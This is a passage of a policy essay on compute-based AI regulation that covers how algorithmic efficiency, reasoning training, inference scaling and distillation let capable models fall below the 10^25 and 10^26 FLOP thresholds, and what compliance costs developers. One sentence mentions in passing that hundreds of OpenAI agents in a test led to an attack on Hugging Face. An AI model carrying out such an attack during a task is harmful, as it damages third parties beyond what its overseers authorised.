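Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since it has campaigned for a federal threshold of 10^25 and its disclosure is a good reason to abandon 10^26. But companies usually guard this information closely, and former employees could easily expose a false statement. If the disclosure is accurate, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were not frontier models under California's SB 53. The law would not have required Anthropic to publish a transparency report for them or to report an incident involving them, though the company may have chosen to do so voluntarily.

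### Who gets the benefit of better methods

Better algorithms make old capabilities cheaper and new ones possible, with very different consequences for a fixed threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect improves the model that a given budget can buy each year, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets.

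Pilz and colleagues imagine a dangerous ability that no model has at first. As methods improve, the companies that spend the most on compute reach it first. Later, a mid-sized company can reach it on a smaller budget, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest companies have moved on to abilities that nobody else has. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

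Because of the access effect, models with a given ability eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. If g is 3, another developer could reproduce it with less than 10^26 after about eight months, and with less than 10^25 after 2.7 years. If g is 6, those times shrink to about five months and 1.7 years. The later model is as dangerous as the original, and more developers can afford to train it. Its developer may also know or care less about safety. A regulator can lower the threshold, but each tenfold cut delays the problem by only 2.1 years if g is 3, or 1.3 years if g is 6, and it brings in many more harmless models.

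The value of g matters much less for the performance effect. A leading company's model crosses the 10^26 threshold whenever its training uses more than 10^26 operations, however efficient the algorithms are. As long as leading companies use better algorithms to improve their best models rather than to reduce compute, a fixed threshold will cover the first models with new capabilities. Early warning depends mostly on covering these models, because nobody has yet had time to prepare for what they can do.

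Anthropic's disclosure shows that companies sometimes use better algorithms to train with less compute. A smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers, and the chips it frees up can go to experiments or later training. When a company advances the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, the American threshold misses the models it should be best at catching. The European threshold is safer in this respect because it is ten times lower. Nesov gives an example in which the compute needed stays higher. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3, an equally capable model would still need about 10^26. That would put it right at the American threshold.

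Cheaper chips also spread old capabilities, but they let a developer perform more operations for the same money, which pushes its models up toward the threshold, whereas better algorithms let them fall below it. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations per dollar of AI chips double about every two years. At that pace, a budget that bought 10^25 operations in 2024 would buy 10^26 by about 2031. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold in a year or two, so the models of a developer that only wants to copy an existing ability will tend to fall below the threshold.

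The real delay between the first model and the cheaper models that match it could be longer or shorter than these figures. Leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows everyone else down. If a company publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, others get the ability without training anything, and the delay disappears. A developer can also shorten the delay by training a small model on a large one's answers.

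The delay helps only if companies and governments use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading companies warn governments about what their models can do and use those models for defense, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This approach works when the better model has the advantage, but it may fail in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. In such cases, they want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of the abilities themselves. A threshold fixed at 10^26 can't do that once training runs below it can produce those abilities.

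## Which gains in capability does a count of training operations leave out?

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of training operations. Developers can also improve a model with computation that the law doesn't count, or with no further training. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, have it learn from a larger model or give it tools such as a web browser. A regulator can offset better algorithms by lowering the threshold from time to time, but the other gains vary too much between models for a single correction to fit them all.

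*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) covers most of the capability gains that a count of training operations leaves out. Epoch AI wrote it with staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent company has to comply with these thresholds, though much of the evidence comes from published test scores. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to ability. The article argues that this has changed in three ways: some kinds of training now add far more ability per operation than others, developers spend a lot of compute on work outside the usual training stages, and what a model can do in practice depends on its tools and how long it runs.

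### Training a model to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics and programming problems. The EU and California both count the compute used in this training at the same rate as pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning adds much more ability per operation than pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored about 10 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, when its reinforcement learning began, and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. Those steps added only about 20 percent to the operations a regulator would already have counted from pretraining the base model.

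OpenAI's o1 shows a similar jump. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10 percent to its training compute. Some of the gain comes from the extra compute o1 uses to answer each question, rather than from its reasoning training.

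The loss figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 fit this account. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the same pretraining loss for GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. By this index, OpenAI gained more from teaching an existing model to reason than from pretraining a better one.

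In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last, because one more tenfold increase from o1's level would have made reasoning training about as large as pretraining. As reasoning training takes up a larger share of compute, a count of total training operations reflects more of the effort behind a model. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations with reinforcement learning included.

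A regulator might want to give extra weight to operations used for reasoning training, but nobody knows how much weight is right. This training works well only on a strong pretrained model, and its value probably also depends on the quality of the grader.

### Letting a model think for longer

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. A user can use more by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Neither the EU nor California counts inference compute. The EU's AI Act refers to activities that improve a model before deployment, and California's SB 53 counts only training and later modifications.

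Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the effect, which amounts to

equivalent training compute ≈ C × m^0.7

where C is the pretraining compute and m is how many times more inference compute the model uses than before. By this rule, the 3.8 × 10^25 model from earlier sections would perform like a 10^26 model if it used four times as much inference compute. The research behind the rule supports exponents from 0.5 to 1, which would make the answer anything from 2.6 to 7 times. Ord's own example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs at roughly the level of a 10^27 model. With an exponent of 0.5, it would reach only 10^26.

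Multipliers that large may not be usable. Many methods reach a plateau, after which more thinking doesn't help. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but they are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single model can use. The gains are largest on long, methodical tasks and on problems whose answers a person or program can check, such as mathematics and code. Hacking is often such a problem, since an attacker can see whether an attempt worked.

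If a model gains ability by using 100 times as much inference compute per answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. This provides some protection by limiting how widely people can use the extra ability, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker who needs answers to only a few problems.

As Ord points out, adding inference compute to the legal total would make the threshold identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer couldn't know before training which duties would apply.

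In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's wording about computation used for training would have to stretch "quite far" to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. Caputo wants governments to monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training compute.

Both essays date from early 2025, when news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Those reports now seem premature, given the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026. But the essays' criticism of thresholds doesn't depend on the reports, because longer reasoning adds ability whether or not pretraining is also improving.

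### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Ordinary pretraining text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can supply the probability it gave to every possible next token, so the student learns more from each example. Companies do this mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its small and medium Llama 4 models.

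Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher model, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these percentages may not hold for today's models.

How large a student looks to a regulator depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a company has a private teacher with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which the teacher wrote. Writing a token needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter. The three amounts of compute are:

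- teacher's training: 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26
- teacher's writing: 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24
- student's training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24

When a student model is trained on text written by a teacher model, the European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to write the text, if the text is private, but not the computation used to train the teacher. SB 53 mentions neither, and the most natural reading is that only the student's own training counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the computation the developer used to arrive at the finished model.

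| What the count includes | Who would count this way | Student's total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | SB 53, on the likeliest reading | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and teacher's writing | European Commission | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| All of it, including teacher's training | Casper and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

For the same model, the highest total is about 70 times the lowest. The Commission also counts discarded text, so if the teacher model generated 10 trillion tokens and the company kept the best 2 trillion, the European total would rise to 2.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

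Casper and colleagues call the omission of the teacher model the "distillation loophole". They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of the stronger R1 model that helped train it. They note that a draft of the EU guidelines counted teachers, while an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, recommended leaving them out. The Commission left them out of the final version in July 2025.

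The Commission's choice not to add a teacher model's full training compute to each student's total is defensible, even if it can be called a loophole. Adding it would cause many false alarms. For example, a company that distilled its largest model into a very weak one for phones would be counted as having trained another frontier model. The teacher is already above the threshold and is usually more capable than its students, so an overseer who has examined the teacher knows a good deal about the worst the students can do.

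This defense fails if the company later improves the student with reinforcement learning, or if the teacher belongs to somebody else. A developer that buys answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how large that model is, so it can't calculate the compute used to generate them. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price of the answers.

### Text and grades from other models

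Text generated by one model can help train another, even if the first model is no larger than the second. A developer can have a reasoning model produce many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass an automatic check and add them to the next model's training data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model. That share is unusually high, and it doesn't measure how much the data improved the model.

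The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. It makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. The exception is practical, but a developer could lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would count the compute behind any synthetic data that the developer itself had released in roughly the previous six months.

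Newer methods are harder to classify. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading rules. It isn't obvious which of that work counts as generating data.

A count of training operations can also leave out compute used for reward models. These models learn from examples to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and a developer may generate millions of responses to train one. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, but the compute used to run them as graders should probably count under the Commission's general rule. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI gives no figure for what reward models add by themselves, so the case for counting them is weaker than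 the case for counting teachers.

Developers can also combine longer reasoning and distillation in a loop. Ord describes how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program started with a model that suggested moves by something like intuition. A search procedure then used the model thousands of times to look ahead, and the program played much better with search than without it. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to directly predict the moves chosen with search, then repeated the process with the improved model. Ord thinks a similar loop with language models might produce explosive growth in capability.

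The European rules could give very different totals for such a loop. If a developer keeps training the same weights, the compute from every round counts. If it starts a new model each round, the earlier models seem to count as teachers, so their training compute would be left out. Five rounds of 4 × 10^24 operations each would total 2 × 10^25 in the first case and 4 × 10^24 in the second, before adding the compute for the generated data.

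### Tools and teams of agents

A model can do more when its developer adds software around it. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives Claude access to external tools and databases, which makes it a far better programmer without further training. OpenAI's o3 scores significantly higher with tools than without them. These gains need no training operations, so the counts used by the EU and California miss them.

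A count of training operations also leaves out how many copies of a model are run. OpenAI's training total would have been the same if it had run one agent instead of hundreds in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Caputo notes that the AI Act's special rules cover "models", a reasonable word when the Act was drafted, although the danger may increasingly come from "systems" and "agents".

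### The two counting rules side by side

| Source of capability | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Training of an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Counted | Counted |
| Training of a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted if private, including discarded text | Not mentioned |
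| Training of a reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Longer reasoning in use | Not counted | Not counted |
| Tools around the model | Not counted | Not counted |

Companies have to interpret SB 53 for themselves where it gives no rule. A prosecutor could argue that generating text for a run is part of "the original training run", a phrase from the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces in its call for comments. It would be much harder to argue that training a separate teacher model is part of that run. The laws in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

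### Broader counting or a lower threshold

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still want to keep them. Heim and Koessler always expected regulators to update the figure and add other measures. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models while they run, finds that researchers increasingly see a training threshold as a useful but insufficient first screen. Even Epoch AI, in its critical article, expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. On this view, lawmakers can capture much of what the count misses by including more kinds of compute and setting the threshold low.

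Counting more kinds of computation would help account for gains from teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, but the count would be hard to check. A cloud company's billing records don't show whether a developer used its chips to generate training text, answer users' questions or run a failed experiment. Of these three uses, only generating training text counts under the European rules. An inspector would need the developer's internal records and would have to decide which model each job had contributed to.

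Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemized reports that describe each activity, show the calculation for it, and justify everything left out. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that it doesn't push a model over the threshold. They admit that developers may label other work as safety work, and that the reports would be a burden and could expose trade secrets. The Commission already expects providers to document their assumptions. SB 53 requires no compute report. It largely relies on companies to disclose evidence about risk, as Ziosi explains, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it.

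Even the total number of operations is hard to estimate from outside. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but chips run faster at low precision. They are usually about twice as fast, and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's newest generation, according to Vladimir Nesov's comment on the thread by backslashN. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the hours they ran but guesses the precision wrong could therefore be off by a factor of two to four, which could be enough to misjudge whether a model exceeds a threshold.

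Developers can also spread a training run over many sites, and then no single data center's records show the total. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that this could make large runs less visible to governments, though it notes that the technique is difficult and its limits are unknown. Leading companies have ordinary reasons to want it, such as the shortage of electricity at any one location.

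Inspectors inside the company would solve several of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute among uses and says it plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But this is a voluntary step by one developer, and the gap between the counting rules matters most for companies that would not volunteer.

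A lower threshold is the more practical half of the defenders' answer because it needs no new kind of measurement. It also leaves a margin for capability gained through longer reasoning. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations would need about 27 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^26. According to IT之家, Anthropic supports a 10^25 threshold even though it expects this to bring more of its own models under regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says rules should also take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

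The margin is too small to cover distillation. The student in the example stays below 10^25 operations under both laws, although it learned from a model trained with twelve times that many. Catching it would require either counting the teacher's training operations as well or setting the threshold near 10^24. A threshold that low would cover many more harmless models.

As a compromise, Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would target the models whose training totals most understate their abilities, and an overseer could still learn the total before training. But reasoning training has become standard among leading developers since Ord wrote, so the lower threshold would now apply to most of the models that matter. Lawmakers would in effect be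 choosing 10^24, and they would also face disputes over which models count as trained to reason.

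## What do thresholds cost the companies they cover?

A lower threshold or a broader counting rule brings more developers under the law, and the harm depends on how much each must spend to comply. The few available estimates of paperwork costs run up to several hundred thousand dollars a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run. Delays and legal risk could cost far more but are harder to predict. No public study seems to have measured what companies have spent on compliance since the European duties began in August 2025.

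### From operations to dollars

A developer that rents its chips can convert a compute threshold into money:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 6.9 million hours to do 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, twice Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 figure. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

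The table adds Nvidia's newer B200. All three rows assume that the chip reaches 40 percent of its peak speed. The hourly prices are also assumptions, because rents depend heavily on the contract's size and length.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Assumed price per hour | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $14 million | $140 million |
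| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | $4 | $12 million | $120 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | $4 | $6 million | $60 million |

The faster chip barely lowers the bill in the second row, because it costs twice as much to rent. Most of the saving comes from using less precise numbers. The European Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that can train at low precision might cross the EU threshold for about $6 million, which many venture-funded startups can afford.

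Besides the final training run, developers pay for researchers and many experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models. A compliance cost that is large relative to the final run may therefore be a small part of the project's total cost.

### Paperwork and staff

California's SB 53 requires little of a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the developer's transparency report needs only seven basic facts, which can go in a model card, a document developers already commonly publish with a new model.

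A large developer must write much more. Its safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

California's legislative fiscal analyses don't help much in pricing this work, because they estimate costs to the state budget rather than to companies. Three other estimates give a rough idea:

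- In September 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated the hours needed to comply with its proposed reporting rule under President Biden's executive order.
- In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, asked several AI models how long companies would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act.
- In 2021, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies studied the costs of the proposed AI Act for the European Commission's impact assessment.

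| Estimate | What it covers | Hours or cost | Cost at an assumed $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Reports from all covered companies together, per year | 5,000 hours | $750,000 |
| Rinehart, first year | One company under the early RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours | $160,000 to $420,000 |
| Rinehart, later years | The same, per year | 280 to 1,600 hours | $42,000 to $240,000 |
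| CEPS | One company's quality management system for high-risk AI | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year | – |

The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report, and its cost estimate works out to about $50,000 per company. This is the most relevant official estimate, but it covers only the cost of reporting, not the cost of the tests that companies report on. Rinehart's range consists of guesses generated by chatbots about a bill that later changed.

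The CEPS figures are for uses such as hiring software, which the AI Act regulates regardless of training compute. The Commission completed its impact assessment before negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models, so European legislators adopted the 10^25 threshold without an official estimate of what crossing it would cost a developer.

All of these are gross costs, which include money companies would have spent without the laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, so for them the laws add less than the full cost of writing one. The three state laws are also similar enough that one framework can largely satisfy all of them, but a company that operates in all three states has to be ready to meet the shortest of their deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance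 with an equivalent federal rule, which would reduce the duplication if such a rule existed.

### Testing, audits and delay

Automated tests are fairly cheap to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in total. Tests for the most serious dangers cost more. A company can't learn from a benchmark score whether its model could help a novice make a weapon, so it may need biologists or security specialists to design the tasks and judge the answers.

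The price of audits is still unknown, because Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028.

Delay could easily cost more than both. Suppose a company finishes a $140 million model and spends another three months testing it. One rough measure of the cost is how much less a competitor would have to spend to match the model after those three months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, the competitor would spend 24 percent less, a drop of about $34 million. If they cut it sixfold a year, the drop would be about $51 million. Even a two-week delay would cost $6 million to $9 million.

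This probably overstates the loss. A company can do much of the testing during training and work on its next model during any delay, and its leading competitors have to test their models too. But the potential loss explains why a company might accept a lot of paperwork yet strongly oppose any rule that could hold up a release.

None of the laws now in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Any delay therefore comes from the time a company needs to do the required work, or from its own decision that the results are too worrying to release the model.

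### Secrets and legal risk

A company may lose more from publishing a document than from writing it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company hurt its competitive position by disclosing that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. The disclosure lets competitors infer how efficient Anthropic's methods are, and they may cut their own training budgets or copy its approach. The AI Act avoids this harm by keeping companies' notices confidential.

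SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. This protects companies, but outsiders may lose the information they most need.

Published outside assessments can omit much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could be a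 safety problem as well as a commercial one, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

The legal risk from crossing a threshold varies widely between laws. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.7 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have paid up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first offense and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the same run, those maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million.

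The EU could fine a startup up to €15 million, which may be more than the startup spent on chips for its model. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but investors and insurers may still take it into account.

Much of a developer's legal risk does not depend on training compute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without relying on an SB 53 report. Strict European product liability rules, which cover software, start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that keeps its model below 10^25 FLOP avoids the AI Act's heaviest duties, but people harmed by the model can still sue.

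### Staying under the threshold

A developer can also avoid the duties by training a smaller model. A company only slightly above the threshold would give up very little by doing so. Under the scaling law described earlier, with an exponent of 0.05, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 raises the model's loss by about 0.5 percent and saves about $14 million in chip rental.

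To stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that had planned to use 3 × 10^26 would have to give up two thirds of its compute, and its model's loss would rise by almost 6 percent. Few leading companies would accept that to avoid paperwork. So if thresholds distort training decisions, the effect should be a cluster of models just below the threshold rather than a general halt to large projects.

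Under SB 53, the small incentive to keep a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations is even weaker for a company that already has one model above it. That company must maintain a safety framework anyway, so keeping its next model below the threshold avoids only the duties tied to that model, such as another transparency report.

### How a fixed cost falls on different companies

Suppose the full duties cost $1.4 million a year: $1 million for five employees and $400,000 for testing and outside advice. The basic duties cost $70,000. These are invented figures, higher than the paperwork estimates because they include testing. The threshold is 10^25 operations, and each of four companies trains one model a year above it:

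- A startup with $50 million in revenue trains a $14 million model and spends $40 million a year on frontier research.
- A retailer with $5 billion in revenue also trains a $14 million model and spends $30 million a year on frontier research.
- A new laboratory with rich investors but only $20 million in revenue trains a $140 million model and spends $1 billion a year on research.
- An established laboratory with $10 billion in revenue also trains a $140 million model and spends several billion on research.

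The table shows the cost of compliance as a share of the cost of each company's training run. In the second column, every company has the full duties. In the third, only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have them, as under SB 53. In the fourth, only companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research have them, as in California's AB 1.

| Company | Full duties for everyone | Revenue test | Research-spending test |
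|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Retailer | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| New laboratory | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Established laboratory | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Without an exemption, the fixed cost is ten times as large relative to a $14 million run as to a $140 million one. The revenue test spares the startup this burden, but of the other two newcomers, the retailer pays the full cost for a modest model while the new laboratory pays almost nothing for a large one. A test based on research spending puts the full duties on the two companies doing the most advanced work.

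Both tests create a second threshold that companies have a reason to stay below. A company with $490 million in revenue would have to pay for the full duties the year after its sales pass $500 million. Because SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, a startup could come under the full duties if a large company took control of it. The added cost in this example is $1.33 million a year, which is unlikely to stop a company of that size from growing or selling itself.

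### Would a threshold of 10^25 burden startups?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, has been the most prominent critic of a federal threshold of 10^25. Constantin reports that in September 2026 he wanted product liability, rather than government approvals, to discipline AI companies. In October he responded to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic by asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of his post, in which he accepts that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but says the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

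Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the costs would reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that wealthier companies could absorb them more easily. He has also said that smaller, more focused models put pressure on the leading companies by being cheaper and faster. If regulation weakened that competition, customers would bear a cost too.

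Sacks is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's budget, as the startup in the first row shows. He is also right that a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year. If operations per dollar double every two years, the $14 million run will cost $7 million in 2028 and $3.5 million in 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast also supports this.

The claim that thresholds would affect "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, because most AI startups build products on models that other companies have trained. Under SB 53, a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's large model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used enough compute of its own to pass the threshold. A federal law could copy that rule. Epoch AI's May 2026 count also implies that at most about 18 companies had passed 10^25 FLOP.

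Thresholds will cover more companies, but lawmakers can give the smaller ones lighter duties. Anthropic says its proposal to lower the threshold is aimed at large developers. Sacks would accept some of these rules for true frontier companies, so his disagreement with supporters of the lower threshold is partly about how to define a large developer. A spending test whose cutoff rises with the cost of frontier research would answer much of his objection. It would not help a mid-sized company just above the cutoff, or satisfy people who oppose any special rules for AI.

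Some who are wary of regulation disagree with him about the existing laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument supports the light duties in the state laws, but not every duty that Congress might attach to a lower threshold.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

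Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. Sacks's argument implies one version, in which a rich laboratory supports costly rules because its smaller competitors will struggle to afford compliance. Anthropic partly fits this description because it drafted a bill, gave it to congressional offices, and could easily afford a compliance team.

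McCandlish replies that a threshold of 10^25 may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. His reason is that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds, but outsiders can't check this.

Even if Anthropic had the most newly covered models, its costs could still rise less, relative to its size, than those of a startup with one. A company that already has a safety framework, a testing team and lawyers pays relatively little to cover another model, while a competitor covered for the first time has to set up all three. The better defense against the accusation is an exemption that spares the startup the full duties.

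Safety advocates have accused Anthropic of the opposite kind of self-interest. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In Hashim's view, the company's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns.

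Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), but still considers it a bad sign that Anthropic offered such terms as a starting point for negotiation.

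Both criticisms could be correct. A law could require a lot of documents, which is hardest on small companies, and still do little to stop a large one from releasing a dangerous model. But an accusation of self-interest is weak evidence of what a bill would do, especially when the accusers have interests too. Sacks, for example, invests in technology startups, which stand to gain from lighter regulation. The costs depend on the bill's duties and exemptions, regardless of who drafted them.

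### What has happened since the duties began

The cost figures so far are predictions or calculations. There is little evidence of actual effects, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a company delaying or withholding a model because it had crossed a compute threshold.

Developers kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU's duties began to apply to new models, and did not hold it back from Europe. Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026, with SB 53 already in force. The laws did not stop frontier development, but they could have delayed a release by a few weeks. Such a delay would be hard to detect because companies rarely publish the dates they originally planned.

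Companies have withheld AI models from Europe, but the best-known case came before the threshold took effect. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute then was over training on Europeans' personal data, which data protection law covers regardless of compute. A year later, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, saying it created legal uncertainty. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties under the AI Act, so Meta was complaining about costs but its refusal does not show how large they are.

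No evidence connects OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models to a compute threshold, so counting the pause as a cost of regulation would be a mistake.

Costs may also have been low because companies haven't done all the work. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI left out risk assessments it had promised, the company avoided some of the cost of compliance and didn't delay its releases. Companies may spend more now that the European Commission can fine them, and once the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

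Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations are weak evidence that companies are keeping projects small to avoid regulation. Anthropic had commercial reasons to use less compute, and if it had been trying to avoid regulation, it would probably not have published that its models were below the threshold and asked for a lower one. Epoch AI's counts are too coarse to show whether other developers' models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26.

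A better test would compare how long Europeans wait for models just above 10^25 FLOP and for models just below it, before and after August 2025. Privacy and competition law apply on both sides of the threshold, so a longer wait only above it would suggest that the AI Act's extra duties caused the delay. Researchers would need accurate compute figures to sort the models, which most developers don't publish.

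## What do thresholds cost open research and open-weight models?

Universities and non-profit research groups bear almost no compliance costs, because few can afford to train a model near a threshold. But they study and adapt large models that companies publish, so a law that discouraged companies from publishing could hurt research even if it covered no universities.

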